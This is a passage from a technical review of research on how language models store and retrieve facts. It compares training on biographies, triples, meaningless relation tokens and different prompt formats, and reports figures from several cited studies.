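Triples may lose this advantage when they are grouped by subject. A Wikidata entry lists many statements about one subject, and if these always appear in the same order, the model can again predict later ones from earlier ones. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on similar biographies that repeated the full name in every sentence. They found that shuffling the sentences was still crucial and the models also needed some variety in wording.

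The training method can also create shortcuts. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a gap-filling model, which learned to restore individual hidden words. It did well on dates of birth and subjects studied but badly on the other attributes, even with varied biographies. If the hidden word is "Bellevue" and the next word is "WA", the model can guess the city from the state without learning whose birthplace it is. The T5 experiments on triples hid the whole subject or object, so this shortcut wasn't available.

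### Varied text about other people

A model can learn to answer questions about a person from a single text if it has read varied text about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, the "celebrities", with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original 100,000, the "minority", kept one biography each. They then gave the model practice questions about celebrities only. It answered 86.8% of questions about the minority correctly, compared with 4.4% without the celebrities.

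The 4.4% score is for biographies shuffled once, not those in the standard order. Including celebrities also helped, though less, when the minority's biographies were in the standard order. In a more realistic version, where Meta's Llama model wrote all the biographies, accuracy on the minority rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in Wikipedia articles and books instead of celebrity biographies, the model's English improved but it still struggled with questions about the minority. The probes suggest that training on the celebrity biographies led the model to attach the minority's attributes more directly to their names.

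Zucchet and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They followed their models through training and found three phases:

1. The model learns which answers are common, such as which universities come up, but not who attended them.
2. Its performance stalls. The more people there are in the data, the longer this lasts, in almost direct proportion.
3. It starts to learn facts about individuals.

During the stall, the model is learning which earlier tokens to draw on. A mechanism called attention determines how much a language model uses each earlier token when predicting the next one, and as the stall went on, the models paid more and more attention to the name when predicting an attribute. To test whether this mattered, Zucchet and colleagues started a new model with the attention patterns of one that had already passed through the stall, and the new model didn't stall.

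Models also got through this phase faster when some people appeared more often than others. The model seems to learn to look facts up by name from the people who appear often, and it can then apply the same method to those who appear less often. Zucchet and colleagues point out that the effect may be especially large in the original experiment, because people in the minority group had only one biography each.

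The celebrity result is a reason to be careful about expecting tables to be harmless. Training on a lot of varied prose about famous lighthouses might help a model use a table in which Tarnholt appears once, but this is a big extrapolation. In the experiments, differences as small as sentence order or the use of pronouns weakened the effect, and a table differs from prose much more than that.

### Practice questions during training

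All the scores so far come from two-stage training, in which the model learns the facts first and question answering afterwards. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried mixed training, in which the model sees everyone's biographies and questions about half the people from the start. On the same fixed biographies, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 9.7% with two-stage training to 86.6% with mixed training.

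The model first learned the answers to the practice questions, which helped it memorise the biographies of the people in them. It memorised the other people's biographies well only later, and its accuracy on questions about them rose last. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. A question links an attribute directly to a name, so the model had stored thousands of facts in this useful form before it had properly learned the rest.

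Questions and answers made up 80% of the training text in this experiment, and accuracy was lower with a smaller share. The first Llama model got about 2% of its training text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Ordinary web data is therefore a weak form of mixed training, and 86.6% probably overestimates its effect on a text that never varies.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, studied why mixing helps. They taught three pretrained models, with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters, about 10,000 invented people, again with one biography each in a fixed order. Mixed training beat two-stage training by over 38 points on held-out questions. Both kinds of model had memorised the biographies and the practice answers, so they differed in retrieval. The result also means that ordinary pretraining doesn't solve the problem,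 at least in models of this size.

As part of their explanation, Zhang and colleagues compared the gradient from a person's biography with the gradient from a question about the same fact. The gradient for a training example gives the direction in which changing the model's numbers raises or lowers the penalty most quickly. In mixed training, the similarity between the two gradients, where 1 means the same direction, stayed at roughly 0.8 to 1 for facts that the model recalled correctly. In two-stage training, the gradients diverged sharply while the model was learning the biographies. Their similarity jumped when training on the questions began, but remained below 0.7.

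If both gradients point in the same direction, the model forms similar internal representations of the fact whether it is reading a biography or a question. A question about someone new then leads the model to where it stored the answer from that person's biography. For people's jobs, 76% of the representations were similar enough for recall after mixed training, compared with 20% after two-stage training.

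In that comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured similarity only along certain directions in the model's internal space. They chose these directions partly because the directions separated successful recall from failed recall, so some of the link between similarity and recall comes from how they measured similarity.

Another of their tests doesn't have this weakness. They gave the models a shortened biography containing only the name and the relation, such as "Meghan Charles was involved in work as", and trained a probe to predict the job. After mixed training, the probe kept 82% of the accuracy it had with the full biography up to that point, compared with only 48% after two-stage training. So the model trained in two stages relied much more on the rest of the biography, as in the original experiments. The relation was also essential, since probes given only the name did far worse.

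They also found that weights that both biographies and questions changed substantially made up only about 9% of those involved in recall but accounted for more than 59% of the model's performance. Mixed training produced more of these weights (about 470,000 in Llama, compared with 380,000).

A labelled triple contains only the name and the relation before the answer, which is also what a question supplies. A model trained on separate triples therefore can't learn to depend on the rest of a biography. It should need mixed training less than a model trained on fixed prose does, although none of these studies tested this. The argument doesn't apply to a table row without its header, because the row lacks the relation.

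### When one wording is enough

A mathematical analysis suggests drawing a more limited conclusion from the biographies than that a fact needs several wordings before a model can use it. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) proves theorems about a simplified language model with one layer, where real models have dozens.

In their setting, there is one relation, such as place of birth, and R different phrases that express it ("was born in", "comes from", "hails from" and so on). The model reads each common fact in K of these phrases and each rare fact in only one. It then trains on n practice questions about common facts. Under certain conditions, the share of other facts that it gets wrong is at most

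R × exp(−nK² / 2R²).

Each practice question connects the question format to the phrases in which the model learned the tested fact. Once the practice questions have covered all R phrases often enough, the model can also answer questions about facts it never practised. If nK is too small compared with R, the error stays above some fixed level, and the model can't retrieve some facts it has stored.

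Suppose there are 50 phrases and 5,000 practice questions. If the model saw each common fact in one phrase, the formula gives an upper limit on the error of about 18, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. With three phrases per fact, the limit falls to 0.006. Xu and Chen found the same general pattern in a full 12-layer GPT-2 trained on statements about films and their directors. Its accuracy on new questions rose with the number of phrasings and the number of practice questions.

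The formula also implies that variety is needed only because language is varied. Labelled triples always use the same word for a relation, such as "architect", so R is 1 and a modest number of practice questions about architects should be enough for all the buildings. This could partly explain why T5 did so well on the film triples with only one format. It would also mean that practice questions about architects don't necessarily help with other relations.

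The theory can't explain why the model failed on the fixed biographies, though. That model had practice questions about 50,000 people and about 50 phrases for each attribute. With those numbers, the formula would allow an error of at most 0.2% even with one phrase per fact, but the real model got about 90% wrong. The 0.2% figure means little, because the theorem's conditions don't hold for a model of that size. But the theory probably fails mainly because each of its sentences contains its own subject and only one fact. The model in the theory therefore can't be misled by pronouns or a fixed sequence of attributes, which are the problems the probes revealed.

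### Repetition, rewording and forgetting

The biography models were trained almost entirely on biographies. In ordinary pretraining, a fact is a tiny part of the text, and its occurrences are separated by long stretches of unrelated material. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) studied this setting by resuming the training of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with invented passages added to its normal training data. One example was a passage about a government of Mars. Some passages appeared 10 times word for word, 100 training steps apart, while others were paraphrased differently each time.

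The probability that the model gave to the right words jumped after each exposure and then fell, quickly at first and then more slowly. The drop was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps since the exposure. A model can therefore learn a fact through many small gains, but only if the next exposure comes before the last gain has disappeared. Chang and colleagues suggest that if the interval between exposures exceeds some maximum, a model never learns the fact, however long the training lasts.

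Identical copies did better than the biographies might suggest. They produced larger jumps than paraphrases did, even when the test itself was a paraphrase. But the model usually forgot them slightly faster, and by the end the two groups were about level. In a version of the model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens, the forgetting rate on paraphrased tests was 0.25 after identical copies and 0.23 after paraphrases. In a version that had trained on 1.5 trillion, it was 0.21 for both.

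Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, think that the disagreement is explained by batch size, the number of text passages a model processes before each update to its weights. They continued training models on 36 recent documents, including scientific papers and court opinions. With small batches, repeating a document improved the models' ability to combine its facts for only about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply. Using nine paraphrases extended the improvement to about 40 exposures. Paraphrases made little difference with larger batches, which also prevent overfitting because they surround the document with more ordinary text. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 passages, while Chang and colleagues used 2,048.

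This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. One had 10 exposures and the other had hundreds. More importantly, Chang and colleagues had the model complete statements that supplied most of the context, while Allen-Zhu and Li asked questions that supplied only a name. A model that depends on context can do well at completing the statements and still fail to answer the questions.

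Changing the kind of text helped more reliably than changing the wording. Lee and colleagues rewrote each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers, and kept the total amount of training text the same. With batches of 1,024, these were the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions about facts in the documents:

| Training text | Correct |
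|---|---|
| None of the documents | 34.3% |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% |
| Originals, paraphrases and rewritten versions | 40.3% |
| Rewritten versions only | 42.3% |

Blog posts and textbook chapters worked about as well as questions and answers, so the questions and answers alone don't explain the gain. The rewritten versions contained the exact answer phrases less often than the originals did, so they didn't give away the answers. The gain was larger in bigger models and almost absent in the smallest, which had 1 billion parameters.

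This raises the possibility that several structured copies of a fact could partly make up for the lack of prose. The same architect might appear in a triple, a table row and a JSON record, each in a different context. But Lee and colleagues tested only versions written in fluent prose that explained the material, and a JSON record contains no explanation.

The timing of exposures also matters. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new people after its main training, it lost much of its knowledge of the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped but didn't prevent the initial loss. Adding a large database at the end of training could have the same effect.

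Exposure counts from clean experiments also don't carry over directly to web data. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture in which seven-eighths of the text was junk. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the junk. The loss was threefold with 300 exposures and 1.3-fold with 1,000, so junk text interferes most with learning rare facts.

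Allen-Zhu and Li cut the 20-fold loss to twofold by putting a special token at the start of every useful passage, even though nothing indicated what the token meant. They compare this to adding a website's name, such as wikipedia.org, to each of its pages. The distinctive layout of a database export might serve as a similar signal. If so, a model could store rare facts from it better than we would expect from their exposure counts.

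## Facts memorised through a meaningless token

A labelled triple names its relation in plain English, but many databases don't. A column may have a heading like `attr_12`, and Wikidata's code for place of birth is P19. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, came closest to testing whether a model can use facts stored this way. Their models memorised pairs of names joined by a token with no meaning, then practised on a few ordinary questions. After that, they could answer questions about most of the pairs they hadn't practised. (The paper first appeared in July 2025, and a revised version followed at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.)

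### Memorising first, practising afterwards

The experiment covers five relations: author, capital, educated at, genre and mother. With help from GPT-4, Wu and colleagues created 100 invented facts for each. One is that Joseph Boyden, a real novelist, wrote a book called *Symphony of the Forsaken*. Training had two phases:

1. Memorising. The researchers added a new token to the model's vocabulary for each relation and gave it random starting values. The model then trained on strings such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", usually for 20 passes. Here [X] stands for the new token, and nothing in the data reveals that it means "mother".
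2. Practice. The model trained on ordinary prompts and their answers, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", for some of the pairs. The token [X] didn't appear.

They tested each model on held-out facts, on ten new wordings per relation, and on the same prompts in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

Most of their results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B. After only memorising the facts, it answered 36% of prompts in the new wordings correctly. After a single pass through 50 practice examples per relation, all in one wording, it answered 76% of prompts about held-out facts correctly in the new wordings and about 95% in the practised wording. The researchers repeated the experiment on seven other models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them improved substantially.

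The other languages also worked well as long as the names stayed in English. When the researchers translated the names too, the models couldn't recall the facts.

The scoring was generous because an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the 50 tokens the model generated. After memorising, the model produced the right name every time when given only "Gene Finley" and no question, presumably because it first generated [X] and then finished the string. Some of the 36% may therefore come from models that repeated their training data instead of answering the question.

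As a control, Wu and colleagues followed each name with small talk about the weather or the weekend. Practice raised the share of replies containing the memorised answer from 3% to 26%, so part of the effect was to make the model more likely to give the answer even when it wasn't asked for. That can't be the whole effect, because when the model had to choose among 100 options, practice raised its accuracy from 35% to 57% on real questions but only from 17% to 21% on small talk.

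Small talk is also an easy control, because it doesn't show what the model would say if asked which university Gene Finley attended. Most names occurred in only one fact, so a model could do well by linking each name to whatever it was paired with and ignoring the relation. Heinzerling and Inui had guarded against this by giving most people both a birthplace and a place of death.

### Deeper memorisation and a single example

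More memorising led to better answers later. These are the results for the author relation, after one pass of practice on 50 pairs:

| Passes spent memorising | Recall through the token | Correct in new wordings | Probability given to the right answer in new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 100% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 100% | 98% | 0.69 |

After three passes, the model had memorised only about half the pairs, which explains most of its low score. Repetition beyond six passes still made the facts easier to retrieve in other ways, but a test of fixed-form recall would not have shown this because recall was already perfect.

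Wu and colleagues used the author relation, which was easier than average, to test how little practice the model needed. After seeing one example fact in one wording eight times, the model correctly answered about 75% of prompts in new wordings. Also with a single example, Llama 2 7B reached 81% after 20 passes of memorising, but only 44% after five.

The meaningless token compared well with ordinary sentences. When Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the facts of all five relations from one sentence pattern per relation, it never got above 55% in new wordings, although it had about as much training text as with the token method. With ten sentence patterns it reached 91%, as did the token method with ten practice wordings. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models trained on sentences had no separate practice phase, but it gives no sign that an opaque relation name hurts accuracy once the model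 has had some practice.

### What practice changes inside the model

Wu and colleagues think that practice gives the token a meaning, which the model can then use for every pair it memorised through the token. To check, they compared the model's internal representation of "Gene Finley [X]" with its representations of ordinary prompts about the same relation. During practice, the similarity to prompts in new wordings rose from 0.58 to 0.71, where 1 means the same direction, while the similarity to small talk stayed at 0.50.

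The model had also begun to sort the pairs by relation before any practice. The researchers measured how much more alike two prompts were when they shared a relation than when they didn't. The difference grew from 0.058 before training to 0.191 after 20 passes of memorising, and to 0.258 after practice. Some of this sorting is to be expected, because all the prompts for one relation ended in the same token.

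Similar representations don't prove that the token is what makes recall possible. Changing the training data provides better evidence, and Wu and colleagues did this in three ways:

- They left out the token, so that the model memorised only the two names side by side. Practice then raised the probability of the right answer slightly in the practised wording and not at all in new ones.
- They replaced the token with an ordinary phrase. The model could learn to answer in a second wording, but this disturbed what it had learned in the first, and accuracy in other wordings fell noticeably.
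- After practice, they taught the model 100 new facts per relation through the same tokens. It could answer ordinary prompts about these facts without practising again.

The first result matters most for structured data, because it means that a model needs to see a name and a value together with a consistent sign of how they are related, even if the sign means nothing yet. A table row without its header may lack such a sign, though the column's position might serve as one.

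Further training can give a memorised pair a meaning that the original data never had. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues took a model that had memorised who was whose mother and trained it on 50 examples of a prompt about who was abusing whom. The model then applied this false relation to the other 50 pairs, while still answering correctly about mothers.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, seem to have this work in mind when they object that switching between expressions of a relation, such as from English "is" to German "ist", is more a linguistic skill than a factual one. They don't dispute that the models recall the facts, but they question whether a model can learn something new from a fact it recalls. They trained models on arbitrary labels for places, such as "crab" for Paris, with the same label for every European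 place, and tested whether the models would also give "crab" for Munich.

Across 70 relations, success depended less on whether a model could recall the original fact (that Munich is in Europe) than on how easily a simple probe could read it from the model's representation of the name. The probe's accuracy correlated with success at between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. Mehri and Schütze call a fact "inert" if a model can recall it but not build on it. Facts memorised through a meaningless token might be inert even if the model answers direct questions about them correctly.

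### Why the fixed biographies failed

Allen-Zhu and Li also taught facts first and questions afterwards, and got 9.7% on fixed biographies. Two differences could explain why Wu and colleagues did so much better. Their strings had only the relation's token between the name and the value, so the model had no other attributes to rely on. Their models had also already learned language from a huge amount of text, while the biography models started untrained.

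Pretraining isn't enough by itself, since Zhang and colleagues' pretrained models still recalled far less after two-stage training than after mixed training. Allen-Zhu and Li mention that another group confirmed their results on a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Pretraining may still be necessary, since Heinzerling and Inui's model did much worse at new wordings without it, but Wu and colleagues didn't try their method on an untrained model.

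The evidence about layout is indirect, because none of these groups taught one pretrained model the same facts in both layouts. The explanation does fit the finding by Zhang and colleagues that models trained in two stages rely on the rest of the biography.

Other differences may matter just as much. Zhang and colleagues taught their models 60,000 facts, six for each person, and counted only exact answers. Wu and colleagues taught 500 facts, mostly one per name, and accepted an answer if it appeared anywhere in 50 tokens of output. A better test would give each invented person six values through six different tokens, then ask for each value separately.

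Recall was also lower in an experiment with real names. Wu and colleagues took 400 real facts for each of five relations and changed the answers, for example making Paris the capital of Germany. For facts it hadn't known beforehand, the model gave the new answer 56% of the time. The model had more facts to learn here, and its existing knowledge of the real names could have interfered.

### Property codes such as P19

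P19 is much like [X] because it is arbitrary and is the same in every statement about a place of birth. If a model has memorised many statements that use P19 between readable names, a few practice questions about birthplaces might be enough for it to answer questions about the others.

A model trained on the web may not need the questions. A Wikidata entry labels P19 as "place of birth", and Wikidata's P19 statements cover many famous people whose birthplaces also appear in the model's training data as prose. The model could learn what P19 means by matching the two. It could then use P19 statements about obscure people, just as Qwen2.5-1.5B could use new facts taught through a token whose meaning it had already learned. This is plausible but untested, because the experiment provided practice only through explicit prompts and answers.

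Each [X] was also a single new token, whereas software usually splits a code like P19 into pieces, perhaps "P" and "19", which occur in other codes and in unrelated text. The model would have to learn what the combination means, which probably takes more examples.

### Subject codes such as Q76

Codes like Q76, which is Wikidata's code for Barack Obama, are harder to learn. All 100 facts about mothers shared one token, so whatever the model learned about the token from one example helped with the other 99. But learning what Q76 means doesn't help with Q77, so the model has to memorise each code separately.

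The failure with translated names supports the same conclusion. The model had learned what the relation meant, even in Chinese, but it couldn't recall a fact it had learned under the name "Gene Finley" when the question used a different form of the name. Practice on other people's names couldn't teach it that the two forms referred to the same person. A numerical code is even harder to connect to the name than a translation, because it doesn't resemble the name.

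Codes also differ in how much meaning they carry. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned models to give the identifiers of biomedical terms. It distinguishes gene symbols, which carry meaning, from the identifiers in two medical and biological vocabularies, which don't. The paper says its results may not apply to pairs such as Paris and France, where both parts are meaningful. Conversely, Wu and colleagues used pairs with a readable name at each end, so their results may not apply to pairs that include a meaningless code.

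If a file contains one raw statement per line, a model asked where Barack Obama was born has to get from his name to Q76, from Q76 and P19 to the code for a place, and from that code to the place's name. Dai and colleagues found that small models are bad at such chains. Wu and colleagues' model chained two facts 36% of the time after 20 passes of memorising, up from 14% without any. But it scored only 16% on the multiple-choice version, so the improvement may not be robust.

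Direction is also a problem if the file gives the code before the name. Wu and colleagues found that training a model to reverse some facts can help it reverse others. After training on reversed prompts for 50 of the mother facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B could reverse 26% of the other 50, up from none.

How much this matters depends on the file. In a full Wikidata entry, the subject's name is in the same record as the statements, so the model may be able to link them directly and have to decode only the values. The invented record for site 4471 does the opposite, naming the architect but identifying the lighthouse only by number. For a famous subject like Q76, other web pages probably give the code and the name together. An obscure subject's code may appear beside its name only once, so the model has few chances to learn the link it would need to answer any question about that subject.

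## Statements, lists and questions: when the form of the request blocks recall

Even when names and relations are readable, the layout of the request can prevent recall. Jang and colleagues trained a small model on ordinary sentences that stated invented capitals. The model could then give almost all of the capitals after "The capital of X is" but none after "- Capital of X:". A second model, trained on the same sentences, got 97.7% right in the list form. The two models differed only in their training before they were given these facts.

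### One set of facts, two training histories

The main experiment used Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, and 2,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals. Training had two stages:

1. Request forms. One model read the first 1,000 facts in five forms: a statement, a key-value line ("Capital of A: B"), a question with its answer, a short dialogue and a command ("Name the capital of A: B"). The other model read the same facts only as statements, with the same total amount of text.
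2. New facts. Both models read the other 1,000 facts as statements only, about eleven times each, scattered through ordinary Wikipedia text. The training data in this stage was identical for the two models.

Jang and colleagues then tested 300 of the new facts with eight prompts. Only the first prompt in the table had appeared in either stage of training. An answer counted as correct if the model's continuation began with the right capital, and the scores are averages over eight training runs.

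| Prompt | Model trained on statements only | Model trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "I know that the capital of X is" | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| "The capital city of X is" | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
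| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |

The two models were equally accurate in the trained wording, with no detectable difference in the probability they gave to the right answer, so the first model hadn't learned the facts less well.

The result extends beyond capitals. In another run, the researchers taught the models five relations together. When tested in the list form, the statement-only model scored below 4% on capitals, currencies, populations and the founders of organisations, while the five-form model scored between 97% and 99%. The statement-only model did better on birth years, at 34%, because the models produce years more readily after a colon.

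Even with four times as many training steps on the new facts, the statement-only model still scored zero in the list form in every run. Repetition hadn't helped with the fixed biographies either, but there the model could depend on the surrounding text. The new facts had no surrounding text, and the model still couldn't use them outside the wording it had learned.

### Practice on other facts

A model can learn a request form from facts that have nothing to do with the ones it will later need. The practice facts don't even have to be true. This table gives the average accuracy on new capitals for two prompts, "- Capital of X:" and "The capital of X:", after different kinds of earlier training:

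| Earlier training | Correct |
|---|---|
| Capitals, as statements only | 1.2% |
| Wrong capitals, as key-value lines | 68.1% |
| Currencies, as key-value lines and statements | 94.4% |
| Other capitals, in all five forms | 98.5% |

Jang and colleagues created the wrong answers by giving each country the capital of another country. They didn't match the amount of text across all four conditions, so their exact ranking means little. But a model that goes from 1% to 68% after reading only false facts must have learned something about the layout.

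A few examples are enough to make a difference. In another version of the experiment, neither model practised beforehand. Instead, the researchers wrote some of the 1,000 new facts in all five forms. They tested only facts that had appeared as statements. Accuracy in the list form rose from zero to 12% with 10 facts in the extra forms, 38% with 50 and 74% with 200. Rewording 50 facts as different statements gave only 0.3%, so variety helped only if it included something like the form of the later request.

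The celebrity effect and mixed training in the biography experiments are examples of the same kind of transfer, as is the practice that gave Wu and colleagues' meaningless token its meaning. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, had already tried to use this transfer with real documents. They trained Llama 2 on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, until the 7-billion-parameter model could predict the text almost perfectly. In the usual order, with practice questions last, that model answered 30.3% of questions about the films correctly. When it was trained on questions about other articles before the new articles, it answered 48.1% correctly. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 46.4% and 62.7%.

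The practice data had to include the articles as well as the questions. When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was trained on questions alone and then on the new articles, it scored only 28.6%. It presumably needed examples of how an answer is embedded in an article, which is harder to learn than the difference between a sentence and a list entry. With the right article in the prompt, it answered 72.2% of the questions correctly, so even after the best training order, the model couldn't recall many of the facts in the articles.

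### The last words before the answer

In Jang's experiment, the failures depended mostly on how the prompt ended. The statement-only model scored zero after "- Capital of X:" but 94.8% after "- Capital of X is". Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the prompt changed almost nothing.

The researchers tried 15 prompts that shared between one and four final tokens with the training sentence. Average accuracy was 2% when only the last token matched, 42% when two matched, 59% when three matched and 97% when all four matched. The word for the relation also mattered. "The capital in X is" worked 89% of the time, but "The chief city in X is" worked only 9% of the time.

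To see what was happening inside the model, Jang and colleagues looked at its internal representation at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. They call this the context state. Their main test was a swap:

1. Give the model "The capital of X is" and record the context state at one layer.
2. Give it "- Capital of X:" and stop at the same layer.
3. Replace the context state with the recorded one, and let the model continue.

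Putting the sentence prompt's state into the list prompt raised accuracy in the list form from zero to 96.3%. The reverse swap lowered accuracy in the sentence form from 99.7% to 2.3%. Inserting a random state of the same size did not restore accuracy, and neither did swapping the representation of the country's name.

The 96.3% is less impressive than it looks, because ending the list prompt with "is" does nearly as well. In the earliest layers, the context state is little more than the last word, but in deeper layers it carries something more general. At one later layer, a state taken from "The weather today is" restored only 2% of answers, while a state from a prompt about a different country restored 70%, and one from a prompt about currencies restored 76%. Recall seems to require a signal that the next word will be a fact about the subject just mentioned, and the signal is much the same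 for all facts.

Jang and colleagues built most of this signal from prompts that don't mention capitals. They took the difference between the states for "The value of X is" and "The value of X:" and added it to the state for the list prompt. Accuracy rose from zero to 92.1%.

A model can show no sign of knowing a fact in one test, yet recall it after a one-word change to the request. Anyone checking whether a model has learned a dangerous fact from a database should therefore try several request forms, including the one used in the database.

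### From a list to a question

None of Jang's experiments, including those in the appendices, tests whether a model that learned a fact from a key-value line can give it in answer to a question. This experiment tested the reverse: the models learned the facts from sentences and had trouble with key-value prompts. The researchers also trained models on key-value lines in the first stage, but they didn't report whether those models could then recall the facts in sentences. None of the eight test prompts was an ordinary question.

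The closest they came was an experiment in which the model learned each new fact as a statement while the researchers shifted its context state towards the typical state for a list entry, a key-value line or a question, chosen at random for each line. When they then tested the model without any shift, accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%. Random shifts raised it to 10.0%. The model trained with the chosen shifts still got 99.5% on "The capital of X is".

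This suggests that a model can still recall facts in ordinary sentences after learning them in a state typical of lists. The evidence is weak because the text itself was always a normal sentence, and the researchers left some lines unshifted, which might have been enough to preserve that recall.

If the rule about final words also holds in the other direction, a model with no relevant practice should do badly. In the triple (Tarnholt Lighthouse, architect, Ilse Marovec), the answer comes right after "Lighthouse, architect,", but the question "Who designed the Tarnholt Lighthouse?" ends quite differently.

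Word order may be a further obstacle. The two prompts that stayed hard even for the five-form model, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", both put the country before the relation, while all five practised forms put the relation first. Jang and colleagues point out that the two hard prompts also share no pair of neighbouring tokens with the practised forms, so order may not be the cause. If it is, a model that learned from triples would face the reverse problem, because a triple puts its subject first and many English questions put it last.

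With practice, a model clearly can learn to answer questions about facts it saw in another form, as T5 did with the film triples. Jang's results show that the practice may involve other relations and may come before the model sees the database. A model trained on the web has read many famous facts both as prose and in lists, and a chat model has also trained on a large number of questions. Some of this training probably helps with an obscure fact in a familiar layout such as "Architect: Ilse Marovec", though it should help less with an unusual database format.

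### Facts that appear in one format and not another

Jang's models were small and learned a few thousand very uniform facts. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) examines whether the same problem occurs in the ordinary training of a larger model. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva followed 230 real facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, through 105 saved stages of the training of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. At each stage they tested every fact in six formats: completing a sentence, filling a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong option, and judging a statement true or false.

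If a model stored each fact once and used that copy for everything, a fact available in one format should be available in every other format the model can handle. Elhelo and colleagues could check this in 1,031 cases. In 47.9% of them, the fact appeared in the second format later than expected or not at all.

That figure probably exaggerates how closely facts are tied to formats. The researchers counted a model as able to handle a format once it could reliably give 25% of the facts in it. A model that has just passed that mark may still fail on many facts because it is bad at the format in general, even if it stores each fact only once.

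Another of their tests avoids this problem. They divided the variation in the model's answers into parts due to the fact, the format, the wording and the combination of fact and format. In the finished model, the combination accounted for 23% of the variation and the format alone for 3%. So the formats were about equally hard overall, but different facts were hard in different formats.

Facts learned through generation carried over better than facts learned through choosing. If the model could already produce a fact in a sentence, a blank or an open answer, the fact appeared on time in other formats in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the pair of formats. If the model could only pick the right option or judge a statement, the range was 3% to 42%. (Both ranges leave out true-or-false judgement as the second format, which was easier to reach from everywhere.)

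The likely reason is that recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found the same difference with 150 invented facts. They trained eight chat models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. All eight learned to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could produce the answer. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

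A good multiple-choice score on facts from a database would therefore be weak evidence that a model can state those facts unaided. It would still be useful to someone who already has a short list of candidate answers.

Elhelo and colleagues also searched older models for small sets of components that mattered for one fact in one format. In OLMo 2 7B, switching off such a set lowered accuracy on countries' official languages by 29% to 89% in the chosen format, and by no more than 8% in any other. They had selected the components for this property, so finding some isn't surprising, but the effect held for wordings they hadn't used in the search. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that training a model to forget a fact in one form leaves it largely intact in others, which separate storage of this kind may help explain.

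None of this shows which format in the training data produced which ability, because the web states facts like the capital of France in many forms. Elhelo's results are about how people ask for a fact, and they support only a general expectation that a fact learned in one narrow form won't automatically be available in all the others.

### Prose is no guarantee of recall

Models often fail to recall facts they saw in prose too. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about sports and weather in 2024. After 40 passes through the articles, the model answered 11% of questions about them correctly.

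They then ran a much larger set of experiments, which produced nearly 700 fine-tuned models. Each model learned facts about people, animals, companies and so on from one kind of text, such as encyclopedia articles or question-and-answer pairs, with roughly 10,000 characters per fact whatever the kind. Question-and-answer pairs taught the facts better than articles did, even when the test was to fill a blank in an article, so a match between the training and test formats can't be the whole explanation.

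Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have trouble recalling facts from the middle of a long document, which fits the results for the fixed biographies. A labelled triple, like a question-and-answer pair, has no surrounding text, so it might teach a fact better than an encyclopedia article does, at least for a model trained on triples and questions. This is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues didn't test triples.

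Two of their other findings are less favourable to databases, many of which consist of thousands of numbers. Numbers were consistently harder to learn than names and categories, especially from articles. The models usually gave a wrong number of about the right size, such as 912 donors instead of 578. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of text rose in proportion.

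These experiments all used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Zhao and colleagues warn that their results don't directly apply to pretraining, where a model sees far more text and where a database would normally appear.

### Whether stronger models narrow the gap

The clearest sign that newer models are less dependent on the request form comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Jang and colleagues repeated their experiment with it and with two other models of about the same size. These are the scores after training on statements only:

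| Model | "- Capital of X:" | "The capital of X:" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.0% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.3% | 48.2% |

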